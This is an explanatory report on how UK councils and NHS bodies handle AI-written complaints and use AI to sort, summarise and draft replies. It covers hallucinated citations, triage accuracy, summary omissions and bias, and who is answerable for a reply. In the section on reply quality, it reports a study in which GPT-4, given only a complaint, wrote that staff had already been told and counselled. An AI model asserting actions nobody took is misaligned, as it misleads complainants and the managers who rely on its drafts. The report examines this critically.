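Even with a good definition of a complaint, officers still have to check the legal references in it. Public bodies have to make rational decisions on accurate facts, and Local Government Lawyer warns that AI-written submissions make officials more likely to act on a misunderstood legal duty. An officer who accepts an invented duty may pay compensation the council doesn't owe, while one who assumes every citation is a hallucination will eventually dismiss a real duty, such as the duty to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled resident.

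The best-known English ruling on invented cases, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), came from a homelessness claim against a council in the High Court. The claimant's lawyers relied on judgments that Haringey's lawyers could not find. According to Local Government Lawyer, the court found that a party had cited authorities that did not exist or were materially misstated, and that AI tools had generated them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* describes courts as willing to impose sanctions on lawyers who put forward false material.

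No such deterrent exists for complaints. Lawyers owe professional duties to the court, but a tenant who writes to a council has no comparable duty to check citations and faces no penalty for getting them wrong. The council must check them itself, as Haringey did, and cannot expect to recover the cost.

AI-written complaints seem to cite real law that doesn't apply more often than invented law. *Parental complaints* (2026), by Stone King, a law firm that advises schools, describes letters full of references to statutes and regulations that are "often irrelevant and at times non-existent". In Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, John Walker of PHP Law recalls "masses" of threats of legal action, but no case in which the action would have been relevant. These are lawyers' impressions, not counts, but they fit the Canadian rulings and American terms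 that have turned up in letters to councils. A foreign judgment can waste more time than an invented one, because the officer can find it in a search and then has to read enough to see that it comes from another legal system. Canadian rulings don't bind English courts, though the courts sometimes find their reasoning persuasive.

To check a citation fully, an officer has to find the judgment or Act, confirm that it supports the claim in the letter and applies in the right part of the UK, and decide whether it affects the complaint. The National Archives publishes judgments free online, but many older ones are missing, so a failed search does not prove that a case is invented. If each check takes 15 minutes, which is only an assumption, an officer needs two and a half hours to check a letter with ten citations. An officer with no legal training may have to pass the letter to a lawyer.

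Officers can avoid much of this work by considering relevance first. If a citation would make no difference even if it were genuine, they can leave it unchecked and explain in the reply that the decision doesn't depend on it. If a citation matters and is wrong, they should tell the sender. The Information Commissioner's Office recommends politely correcting mistakes about FOI law, and the same advice makes sense for complaints, since an uncorrected error is likely to reappear in the next letter.

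### A worked example

Suppose a council tenant, Ms A, emails her landlord a 20-page complaint. The first ten pages accuse the council of negligence and human rights abuses and threaten court action within 14 days. On page 11 she explains that the lift in her block has been out of order for seven weeks. She reported it twice. She lives on the sixth floor, uses a walking frame and has missed two hospital appointments.

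The letter then cites a non-existent English judgment that supposedly gives landlords 48 hours to repair a lift, and a real Canadian ruling to support her demand for a rent refund. On page 17 she asks for all records of lift faults in every council block since 2015.

| Part of the letter | What the officer does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The broken lift | Logs a stage-one complaint, sends Ms A a definition of it and investigates, while the repair goes ahead | Five working days to acknowledge, then ten to reply |
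| The invented judgment | Looks for it, because a 48-hour rule would change the answer, then explains that the council could not find it and gives the repair standard that applies | In the complaint reply |
| The Canadian ruling | Explains that it does not bind an English landlord, and decides the refund claim on its merits | In the complaint reply |
| The request for lift records | Passes it to the FOI team as a separate request | 20 working days from receipt |
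| The threat of court action | Tells the legal team, but does not use the threat as a reason to refuse the complaint | None |

The officer should phone Ms A the same day rather than wait for these deadlines, because she can't get to hospital and landlords have to consider whether a resident is vulnerable or at risk. Her complaint mentions this only after page 10, so an officer who stopped reading there would miss it.

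The false citations do not defeat her claim to compensation for seven weeks without a lift. The housing code requires any remedy to reflect the effect of the landlord's failure on the resident. The council might well owe her something under its own compensation policy, even though the Canadian ruling does not support her claim.

Her FOI request is valid, although she never mentioned the Act and put the request near the end of a complaint. Suppose the council holds 1,200 fault reports and needs 15 minutes to find and extract the information in each. That would take 300 hours, which is over the 18-hour limit, so the council can refuse on cost, but it must advise her on how to narrow the request. The limit allows for 72 reports. If 30 of the reports concern her own block, the council could offer to provide the information from those, which would take seven and a half hours of work. It would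 have no good reason to call the request vexatious, since this is her first and she has an obvious interest in the answer.

If Ms A sends another long letter before the council replies, the officer adds any related new issues to the same investigation, unless doing so would unreasonably delay the reply. If she writes after the reply to say she is still unhappy, the complaint moves to stage two. She doesn't have to explain why, and the council must give the case to someone who did not handle it the first time.

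## Using AI to sort and summarise complaints

An officer would have to read all 20 pages of Ms A's hypothetical letter to find the broken lift, the missed hospital appointments and the request for records. AI could take over part of that work by sending the letter to the right teams and summarising it for the caseworker.

Public bodies have used machines to sort correspondence for years. PublicTechnology's *Department for Transport develops AI tool for handling correspondence* (2018) describes a prototype that matched parliamentary questions to teams with 90% accuracy. There is less evidence on summarising, and the best British evidence comes from asylum interviews and planning consultations, not complaints.

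### How software sorts a letter

The simplest method relies on individual words. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses it on messages from people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software searches each message for particular words and phrases, each with a weight, and combines the weights into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a set threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. DWP derived the weights from old messages, some of which staff had marked as urgent.

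With an LLM, staff can instead write a list of categories and have the model choose the best fit. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) sorts its emails this way, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A second DWP tool, for paper letters, uses a smaller language model. It turns each category into a statement, such as "this letter is about a change of address", and estimates how likely it is to be true given the letter's text.

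All these methods have trouble with a letter that has several purposes if the software allows only one label. Ms A's letter needs at least three labels, because it is a complaint, contains an FOI request and comes from a vulnerable resident. If the software labelled it only as a housing complaint, the FOI team might never see the request on page 17, even though the 20 working days to answer it would run from the day the letter arrived. AI-written letters may mix purposes more often than others, since a chatbot can easily add a demand for records.

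### What sorting software misses

Central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, so some figures are available. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to do the same, so a missing record is weak evidence that a council has no such tool.

DWP uses its word-based tool on about two million messages a month. In 2024 its recall was 79.7%, meaning it flagged about four in five urgent messages. Its precision was 15.3%, so there were between five and six false alarms for every correct flag. That balance is sensible for this task because a case manager can check a false alarm quickly, whereas missing a threat of suicide could lead to a death. Case managers read every message, so they still see urgent ones that the tool misses, but in the ordinary queue.

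The true recall may be lower than 79.7%. When DWP staff marked the old messages, they looked only at those containing certain keywords, so an urgent message without these words could enter the data as non-urgent. If the software misses such a message, the mistake doesn't lower the measured recall. Chatbots could make this problem worse by rewriting "I can't go on like this" as "significant emotional distress".

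FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* describes a tool used since March 2024 on an average of 30,540 emails a month. The tool identifies the type and theme of each email, finds standard replies for repeat enquiries and marks emails that need no response, but it does not write replies. FCDO says it chooses the correct category for about 60% of emails. If that rate held for the whole mailbox, about 12,000 emails a month would start in the wrong category.

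The model it replaced scored only about 34%, although FCDO also lists a score of 73% for what appears to be the same model. FCDO does not explain the difference. One possible cause is that developers trained the older model on emails cut down to the part that showed the category. Real emails also contain other text, and a 20-page complaint contains far more of it.

The "no response required" label carries the greatest risk for the person writing. It was 90% accurate in testing, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were letters that deserved a reply. Microsoft's content filter can also block messages it classes as offensive or too sensitive, and FCDO then labels them as offensive so that someone can review them. A description of a sexual assault might trigger such a filter. FCDO says staff review all emails after sorting and can change the labels.

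DWP's tool for paper post processes about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may be at risk, for example from suicide or domestic abuse. DWP's document on the tool, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, gives no accuracy figures. Developers tested the tool on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. After launch, staff checked its output every day, which helps to find false alarms but is a poor way to find people the tool failed to list.

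To find those people, someone has to read a large sample of the letters that the software did not flag, ideally without seeing its labels. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, 100 of which reveal a serious risk, and its software performs as well as DWP's word-based tool. The software would flag about 80 of the 100 and leave the other 20 among roughly 9,500 unflagged letters. If staff read 200 of those at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of the 20. They would have to read about 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

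A small sample of letters is enough to find common errors. If the software sends 5% of letters to the wrong team, a sample of 200 should contain about ten examples. To find rare and serious errors, an office would do better to start with cases that turned out badly and check what label each letter received. FOI requests answered late because they first went to the complaints team are also worth checking.

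### What "95%" means at Buckinghamshire

Buckinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust uses a tool called Quail to look for themes across complaints, enquiries and incident reports, so that managers can spot problems that affect many patients. The trust's entry for the Health Service Journal's 2025 awards, *AI-powered natural language processing tool boosts complaint detection by 95 per cent*, reports that Quail found 44 complaints about end-of-life care over 21 months, while manual methods had found two.

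The 95% appears to be the 42 extra complaints divided by the 44 that Quail found. Calculated in the usual way, as an increase on the original two, the improvement would be 2,100%. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because neither shows how many of the 44 really concerned end-of-life care or how many relevant complaints Quail missed. The entry mentions tests against expert classifications but gives no results.

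Staff may have read and answered the complaints from all 42 grieving families but filed them under broader headings such as communication, because the manual system had a limited set of categories. The comparison therefore doesn't show that staff overlooked these families. The trust says the complaints revealed previously unknown problems with consent forms for decisions not to attempt resuscitation.

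All of this comes from the trust, which built Quail with a supplier, Quantium, and was competing for an award, although HSJ says its editorial team validates entries. Quail's finding that patients struggled to reach departments by phone has better support, because the trust's chief executive commissioned "mystery patients" to test access and they had the same problem.

### Summarising a single long document

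To summarise a complaint, an office gives an LLM the letter and an instruction, such as "list each issue, the relevant dates and what the writer wants". The model writes new text rather than copying out the important sentences, so it can leave out a grievance, merge two incidents or attach a date to the wrong event. It can also present the letter's false legal claims, such as a non-existent 48-hour repair rule, to the caseworker as fact.

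Omissions are the hardest of these errors to notice. A caseworker can check a date in the summary against the letter, but the summary gives no sign that a grievance has been left out.

The most informative British trial is in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, so they are similar in length to the longest complaints, though not necessarily in content. In two eight-week phases during 2024, one group of decision-makers logged 334 cases using LLM summaries of the transcripts, and a smaller group logged 95 cases without them. The group with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review each transcript.

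Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. If the same rate applied to Wiltshire Council's 783 formal complaints, about 70 summaries a year would be faulty. The trial used 2024 models. Current ones probably make fewer errors, but an office would still need to measure the rate on its own letters.

The Home Office found no clear difference in decision quality between the two groups, but specialists had checked the summaries first, and decision-makers never saw the ones that failed. The trial therefore doesn't show whether decision-makers would have caught the errors themselves. The 23-minute figure covers only the decision-makers' time, not the specialists'.

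In a survey of decision-makers that received 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. About six respondents (23%) were not fully confident in it. Some interviewees said they had saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. An office could avoid that problem by requiring a page number for every issue, which would make false statements easy to find but wouldn't reveal omissions. The Home Office had not put the tool into operational use when a minister answered the question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

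A summary can also give the wrong impression even when each sentence is accurate. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* tested whether LLM summaries of care case notes differed by gender. Summaries by Google's Gemma model mentioned physical and mental health more often for men and described men's needs more bluntly, for example writing that a man "is disabled" but a woman "requires assistance". Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A caseworker who ranks complaints by their summaries could put a woman's complaint below an equivalent one from a man without making a visible mistake. Because the two models differed, an office can't assume its own is free of the problem, but it could check by changing only the gender in a set of letters and comparing the summaries.

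### Summarising hundreds of responses together

When planning officers consult on a local plan, the document that sets out where a council will allow building, they need to summarise what hundreds of people said. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning and the University of Liverpool developed a tool called PlanAI to do this, and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) funded pilots at five more authorities.

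In the first trial, the time needed to analyse responses fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports an efficiency gain of around 90% across the five later pilots, but does not explain how the authorities measured it. MHCLG also warns that these figures cover only one part of the process. At some authorities, redacting responses, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable took two to three weeks. Councils may have to do some of that work anyway, particularly the redaction, but for a small consultation the preparation could easily take more time than the tool saves.

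Officers also had to correct the results. In Greenwich, which received 3,000 comments from 600 people, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made the problem worse. Some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. MHCLG advises officers to treat the output as a very good first draft. In Greater Cambridge's most recent consultation, respondents could opt out of AI summarising. About 5% did, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

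The main danger of a collective summary is that it may leave out unusual responses. In planning, one objector who knows that a field floods every winter may matter more than 500 who dislike the design of the houses. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this effect in 18 LLMs, using Americans' written opinions on public questions. For two of the questions, each model summarised 1,000 opinions, and the researchers scored how well the summary covered each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariffs, the opinions of people who believed most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

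Those gaps are small in absolute terms, but the overall scores of the best and worst models in the study differed by only about 0.07. The researchers also found gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 when they used software to pick out unusual opinions, compared with almost none between groups chosen at random. The scores are estimates from a model that was trained on human ratings and matched people's judgements only moderately well. There is therefore better evidence that LLM summaries favour common views than there is for the size of the effect.

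AI-written objections could add to the loss of personal detail. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on proposed US regulations, found that 60% of the points in LLM-written comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in human ones. Personal experience almost disappeared, making up 0.8% of the points in the LLM-written comments. The study did not cover summaries, but it raises the same worry about them. If a chatbot has already replaced an objector's account of a flooded field with a paragraph on consultation duties, a summary cannot restore that account.

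An officer could check a collective summary by reading a random sample of responses and seeing whether the summary includes each one's main point. But a random sample will often miss rare responses. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which analysed 1,260 comments on a US food programme, suggests comparing how different models interpret the same comments. Officers could then concentrate on the responses that the models interpret differently, though they would still miss any point that all the models had missed.

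### What the regulator and the ombudsman expect

The Information Commissioner’s Office accepts a wide range of AI uses in FOI work, which it presents as current or potential benefits:

- sorting incoming requests and monitoring response times
- searching records, and suggesting information that is already public before someone makes a request
- helping to draft responses, especially in plain English
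- summarising large datasets or complicated documents for release
- improving redaction
- publishing frequently requested records without waiting for a request.

The guidance sets fairly light conditions. Staff must check that a summarising tool's input and output are both correct. They must be confident that redaction software isn't hiding information people are entitled to see, and they must follow data protection law whenever a tool processes personal data. The item on summaries covers information a body is about to release. It does not mention summarising the request itself, although the guidance does not rule this out.

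Prompts and AI outputs that staff create for work are also recorded information under the Freedom of Information Act. If an officer asks an AI assistant to summarise a batch of planning objections and the software saves the conversation, an objector can request it. Exemptions may apply, particularly for personal data, but a public body cannot withhold a summary just because it is inaccurate. An objector could discover that the summary left out their point.

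The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) is stricter about its own staff. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) requires trained staff to review any AI output used in an investigation before it enters formal casework. Staff must report incidents such as an unchecked, inaccurate AI summary that would affect a complainant. The policy bars AI from making decisions on complaints that have passed triage. It does not rule out automated decisions during triage, where PHSO promises human reviews as a safeguard.

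### How far councils have gone

Adoption figures for councils are high, but they are weak evidence that councils use AI to handle complaints. In the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), 95% of responding English councils were using or exploring AI. Only a third of councils replied, and just over half of those that did described themselves as beginners. The most common uses were internal, such as human resources and meeting minutes.

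Fenning (2026), a University of Birmingham review in *AI in Local Government*, drew on 101 published case studies and interviews with 35 people. Customer service was the largest area of use, mostly through chatbots that answer residents' questions. In one case study that comes close to complaint sorting, Birmingham City Council reported that a mailbox bot indexes 55% of its emails and has freed more than 5,500 staff hours. Forty-four of the case studies quantified the benefits, and 14 gave them a monetary value. Fenning did not independently verify any of these claims, which came largely from the councils and their suppliers.

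Fenning also found that the reported time savings came from work that staff could check easily. An officer who attended a meeting can quickly tell whether an AI transcript of it is right. But a caseworker can't check a summary of an unfamiliar 20-page complaint without reading the complaint, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Wiltshire Council, which is considering AI summaries of long emails, would have to decide how often its officers should still read the originals.

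## Using AI to draft the reply

Wiltshire Council was considering AI for first drafts of its replies as well as for summaries. The Department for Education has already built a drafting tool and published a detailed description of it. That tool answers questions about policy, which is easier than replying to a complaint, where the reply has to explain what went wrong for one person.

### The Correspondence Drafter

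The department has to answer about 1,000 outside queries a month. Its officials rely on "standard lines", approved wording that policy teams keep in briefing packs of 20 to 200 pages. They used to search the packs by hand, copy the relevant lines and write a reply around them. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a transparency record from December 2025, explains how the tool takes over the search and the first draft:

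1. Before anyone uses the tool, software converts the text of the briefing packs into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. An official pastes in the email, and the tool retrieves the passages that are closest to it in meaning.
3. An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes a reply from those passages. The official can adjust the tone and the intended audience.
4. The official edits or rewrites the draft, copies it into a new email, checks it again and sends it.

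The tool gives the model the department's own wording to work from, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. An ordinary chatbot might answer a question about school admissions with rules it learned from another country. If the packs don't cover the query, the tool should return a set message that the information is not available.

The department rates the overall risk as low and lists two specific risks. One is hallucination, which it expects to control by restricting the tool to briefing packs. Retrieval makes hallucination less likely, but the model can still misread a passage or combine two rules that apply to different people. It will also repeat outdated information from an old briefing. The packs listed for training and testing included one on period products from October 2022 and one on English from August 2023. An official searching by hand could copy the same outdated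 text, but might notice the date on the cover.

The other risk is that staff rely on the tool too much. The department responds that the information in the packs is public and that staff can return to the manual process if the tool is unavailable, but neither fact will make a busy official read a draft more carefully.

The department calculates that the new process is 30 times quicker, because drafting should take about one minute instead of about 30. It does not say how many letters it timed. The one-minute figure also excludes the official's checks, which include finding the passage each sentence came from, something an official who had written the letter would already know. If checking and editing took ten minutes, the whole job would take 11 minutes, which would still be a large saving but slightly less than three times as fast.

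It is less clear how widely officials use the tool. In December 2025 the department described it as a pilot that had not yet entered user testing, with four of about 400 planned briefing packs loaded. Made Tech's *AI powered efficiency at the Department for Education*, an undated account by a technology company that helped design the system, reports positive feedback from users in a private trial. The department's record lists no external supplier, so it appears incomplete.

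According to Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*, the Department for Education said its Correspondence Drafter would support some types of public correspondence from early 2026, but it was unclear whether these included formal complaints. The department hopes the finished version will deal with 80% of its queries. The tool was therefore a pilot at the end of 2025 and probably in limited use during 2026. It is uncertain whether officials were still using it by the end of that year.

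Even a full rollout would provide little evidence about using AI to answer complaints. A briefing pack on how school admissions work doesn't contain the reason a school lost a particular child's application.

### The results from Newham and Frimley

Two NHS bodies have reported results from using AI on real complaints. One is Barts Health, whose *Improving patient experience with the help of AI* describes a project at Newham Hospital in east London, where the complaints team used Microsoft Copilot. Over six months, the team cut the time it spent drafting letters by more than half, answered more patients more quickly and "significantly" reduced the number of cases it had to reopen. Staff reviewed and approved every letter, and people still investigated the complaints. Like Wiltshire, the trust started using the software before its guidance on safe use was ready, and it was still developing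 that guidance when it announced these results.

The fall in reopened cases is the most interesting claim, because it depends on what complainants did after reading the letter. But Barts Health gives no numbers, and a fall from ten cases to five, for example, could easily be due to chance. Patients who received a letter in the sixth month also had little time to object. And if staff spent the time they saved talking to patients, those conversations may have settled more complaints than the letters did. The hospital could still call that a success, but another hospital would not get the same result by buying Copilot and cutting its complaints team.

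Quail, the tool that Buckinghamshire Healthcare uses to find themes in complaints, can also draft letters. NHS Frimley, which uses it too, is an integrated care board, a body that plans and pays for local NHS services. According to the HSJ award entry for Quail, the tool cut the time to draft a reply there from three hours to one minute and saved 480 hours of administrative time in seven weeks.

At three hours a letter, 480 hours amounts to about 160 letters, but the entry does not give the number Frimley sent. It also compares the time a person takes to write a letter with the time software takes to produce an unchecked draft. If an officer then spent 45 minutes checking the draft against the case file and correcting it, the work would be about four times as fast, not 180 times.

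Kenyon (2025), who works for Quail's supplier, Quantium, gives similar figures for an unnamed NHS organisation, where officers used to spend two to four hours on each letter and the software now drafts one in seconds. The organisation is probably Frimley, so these figures are not independent support.

The Newham and Frimley figures for drafting time exclude the investigation, in which someone reads the medical notes and asks the ward what happened. Neither account describes a comparison group of similar complaints that staff answered the old way during the same months, so extra staff or an easier mix of cases could have contributed to the improvement. The accounts also don't report what complainants thought of the letters.

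The award entry also makes Quail's drafting sound more widespread than it is. It lists NHS Lothian in Scotland as an adopter, but NHS Lothian's *Freedom of Information* (2026), a response from April, states that the health board had not fully implemented Quail for complaints, did not use it to generate letters and was still negotiating with Quantium. A later HSJ award citation describes Quail as available to trusts across England through a shared NHS data platform, but does not state how many use it to write to patients.

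Local Government Lawyer cites a report that about 40 schools also use a complaints management platform that includes AI help with drafting replies.

Research on a related task gives reason to doubt the largest claims. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload was lighter. A reply to a complaint takes much longer to write than a typical message to a patient, so AI could save more time on it, but staff would also have more to check.

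### What a good reply contains

Letters written entirely by people do not set a high standard for AI drafts to meet. Kenyon cites a report by Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, in which more than half of those who complained about NHS care were dissatisfied with both the process and the outcome. Some would have been dissatisfied with any letter, because they had waited more than six months for it or the hospital had rejected their complaint.

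A good reply establishes the facts, answers each issue in the complaint definition, apologises where the body was at fault, offers a remedy and explains what happens next. It does not need to answer every paragraph of the letter. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, likewise advises organisations to identify the core issues and respond to those that are material.

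Research on apologies helps explain why the other parts matter. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, summarises earlier work in which an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation built more trust than compensation alone. In studies of robots, people also thought a robot that apologised was more capable if it offered a plan to fix the mistake. A letter that says only "we are sorry you feel let down" contains no acknowledgement, explanation or plan.

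An LLM can help with every part of the reply, but it can't supply the decisions. For Ms A, the hypothetical tenant with the broken lift, the work might divide like this:

| Part of the reply | What a model can do | What the officer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Put events in order and point out gaps in the file | The repair records, and accounts from Ms A and the contractor |
| An answer to each point | Compare the draft with the list of agreed issues | A finding on each issue |
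| An apology | Suggest plain and specific wording | A decision that the council was at fault |
| A remedy | Set out the offer clearly | The amount, and the authority to offer it |
| The next step | Add the standard wording about stage two | A realistic date for the repair, and someone to make sure it happens |

Problems arise when the model also supplies information that should come from the officer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how natural this can look. A patient had emailed a Singapore hospital to complain about a rude member of staff. In the published prompt, GPT-4 had to act as a patient relations manager and reply to the email. The prompt included no findings from an investigation, but GPT-4 wrote that the clinic manager had been told, that the employee "has since been counselled" and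 that her behaviour would affect her annual review.

The hospital's reply described almost the same steps, so the statements may have been true. The researchers may also have given the model more information than the published prompt contains. But a model given only the complaint has no information about what the hospital did about it. In a real office, the patient could receive a warm, detailed account of action that nobody had taken, and a manager who hadn't investigated the complaint would have no reason to doubt it.

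An officer can reduce this risk by first writing the findings as notes, then asking the model to turn them into a letter. In Ms A's case the notes might record when the lift failed, when the contractor came, why the part was late and what compensation the council will pay. The officer can then check each factual sentence against the notes. This saves less time than generating a reply from the complaint, because someone still has to investigate before the drafting starts.

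### How people judge AI-drafted replies

People who don't know who wrote a reply often prefer the AI version. Yong and colleagues asked 188 people, most of them healthcare workers, to compare GPT-4's replies to 19 real complaints with the hospital's own. For each complaint, between 79% and 97% of them preferred GPT-4's reply. The median empathy score was 8 out of 10 for the AI replies and 4 for the human ones.

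The AI replies were also about three times as long, averaging 238 words against 76. A two-line apology from a hospital can seem dismissive even when it is accurate, so part of the advantage may come from the extra length. The complaints were simple and needed little investigation. The raters had not made the complaints themselves, so they couldn't tell if a polite letter got the events wrong.

Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, tested a more cautious use of AI. They had GPT-4o edit Chinese local officials' replies to 20 real messages to improve clarity, politeness and empathy. Each of 220 citizens rated six replies, three of them edited, without knowing AI was involved. For complaints, average satisfaction rose from 3.79 to 4.00 on a five-point scale. Across all types of message, the editing raised ratings for politeness by about a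 third of a point and for trust by about a quarter of a point, but for clarity by only a tenth.

In this design an official had already decided on the answer, which is closer to what a careful council would do. The gains were modest, and the participants were mostly graduates under 36, who may be easier to please with a well-written email than the average complainant. The model also had instructions to reassure citizens, where appropriate, by outlining the steps being taken, so an officer would need to check that those steps were real.

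Zhang and Nie also asked 214 civil servants to rate citizens' messages. The civil servants thought a complaint called for less empathy when AI had softened its language, with an average score of 3.24 instead of 3.50. The effect across all types of message was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that complainants who use a chatbot to tone down their distress could get a less sympathetic reply.

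Telling people that AI drafted a reply makes them somewhat less satisfied with it. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at an American health system. Participants read replies to questions about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. The researchers varied the real author and the stated author separately, so some people read a doctor's words under an AI label.

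AI-written replies to patients scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale than human-written ones, regardless of the label. Replies labelled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower than those labelled as human-written, no matter who wrote them, so the gain from AI writing was larger than the loss from the AI label. But doctors had checked the AI text for accuracy, and the patients were asking for information, not for someone to admit a mistake.

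An apology may lose more from the label because its value depends partly on whether the sender means it. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read short personal messages, including apologies, and treated those labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Claessens, Veitch and Everett ran five studies with 3,649 British participants for *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the University of Kent's summary of the research, people who use AI for social tasks risk seeming to care less, while practical uses such as writing code attract far less criticism.

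These studies are about individuals, and people don't expect a parking department's letters to be heartfelt. Replying about a missed bin collection is close to a practical task, but a bereaved family receiving a hospital's letter may reasonably want to know that a person thought about what to say. People can prefer an AI's words and still want a human to write to them, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates.

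*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, suggests that a public body could be making a mistake if it says nothing about its use of AI. Participants who learned at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but their view of the institution did not worsen. Those who found out afterwards trusted the source substantially less. Complainants have a good chance of finding out, because the prompts and drafts that staff keep are open to FOI requests.

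The wording of the disclosure can help. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five disclosure statements, and the most popular named the doctor as the author, "with the support of automated tools". A council could name the officer who investigated the complaint and say that AI helped with the wording, if both were true.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models probably write at least as well, but attitudes to the label could have improved or worsened as people have grown used to AI. None of the experiments followed British complainants who received an AI-drafted reply to their own complaint, which is the evidence a council would most want.

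### The objections to AI drafting

Deborah Evans of Lawyers in Local Government told Peters that using AI to respond "doesn't necessarily work". The article does not give her reasons, but another lawyer it quotes, Amardeep Gill of Trowers & Hamlins, describes an "endless cycle of back and forth" on certain complaints. Replying faster won't end that cycle if the original problem remains unsolved. Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology & Innovation, however, thinks councils can cope if they use AI agents to reduce their own administration. His organisation is also exploring agents that would deal with residents directly, but insiders told Peters that councils' in-house teams had not yet developed bots that could respond adequately.

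CMS makes three more specific objections: AI replies can breach confidentiality, introduce errors and sound impersonal enough to cause more conflict.

How serious the confidentiality objection is depends on the system. An officer who pastes a patient's complaint into a public chatbot may be sending medical details to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. Newham used an NHS-approved version of Copilot, and the Department for Education runs its drafting tool in its own secure computing environment. Even an approved system won't prevent every breach. If an officer gives the model a whole case file, the draft could mention another patient or reveal which neighbour reported a problem. Someone has to check the draft for information that should not be in it, as well as for mistakes.

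The most serious problem is errors, and Local Government Lawyer warns that an AI-assisted answer to an AI-assisted complaint could compound them. If the council's model relied on Ms A's complaint, it could draft an apology for breaking the invented 48-hour repair rule. By sending it, the council would admit in writing to breaching a duty that doesn't exist. A system that retrieved the council's real repair policy would be less likely to make this mistake. Local Government Lawyer adds that AI tools may miss a safeguarding or equality issue, and a reviewer who reads only the draft would miss it too.

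Barts Health responds to such worries by saying that staff carefully review and approve every response. That is a good safeguard if the reviewer investigated the complaint, because they will notice if the draft mentions a phone call that never happened. A manager who approves 20 fluent letters in an afternoon probably won't notice, regardless of who is legally responsible for the letters.

The complaint about tone is the weakest of the three, at least for a single letter. In the experiments, AI made replies seem more polite and more empathetic. The complaint is stronger when an office sends hundreds of letters. If two families compare their replies and find the same sentence of condolence, neither will believe it. Human officers reuse sentences too, and the Department for Education has standard lines for that purpose.

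Jen Persson of Defend Digital Me, a campaign group, told Schools Week that AI rarely reduces the time and effort that correspondence takes. The Newham results suggest otherwise for drafting, though the effect on an office's total hours is a separate question. Barts Health's best argument comes from Bumi Akinmutande, its central complaints manager, who expects AI to free staff for direct contact with patients. For someone like Ms A, a phone call in the first week could be worth more than a better letter in the third. Barts Health doesn't say how many more conversations staff had with patients at Newham. A complaints team could check whether patients were getting more of its time, and not just faster letters, by counting its calls before and after it introduced the software.

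## Who is answerable for a reply drafted by AI

An officer who answers a complaint has to decide whether it is justified and then put the decision into words. Few legal rules govern the wording. Officers have always borrowed sentences from templates and colleagues, and they can borrow them from a chatbot too, provided the letter is accurate. The law is stricter about the decision, which must come from someone authorised to make it.

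In practice, software that drafts a reply can also end up deciding the complaint. If the officer handling Ms A's complaint about the broken lift sends a model's draft refusing compensation without first making any findings, the software has in effect made the decision, although nobody at the council intended that.

### Why a public body can't blame the software

A public body is answerable for the letters it sends, whoever or whatever drafted them. For NHS complaints in England, regulations from 2009 require a written response signed by a "responsible person", who in a hospital trust is the chief executive or someone the trust has authorised. The response must explain how the trust considered the complaint and what it concluded, so the signatory vouches for the investigation as well as the wording. The same regulations cover complaints about councils' adult social care.

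Councils usually delegate their functions under section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, which allows delegation to a committee, an officer or another council, but not to software. A council can let an officer with power to settle claims up to £500 use a model to write the offer, but it can't transfer that power to the model.

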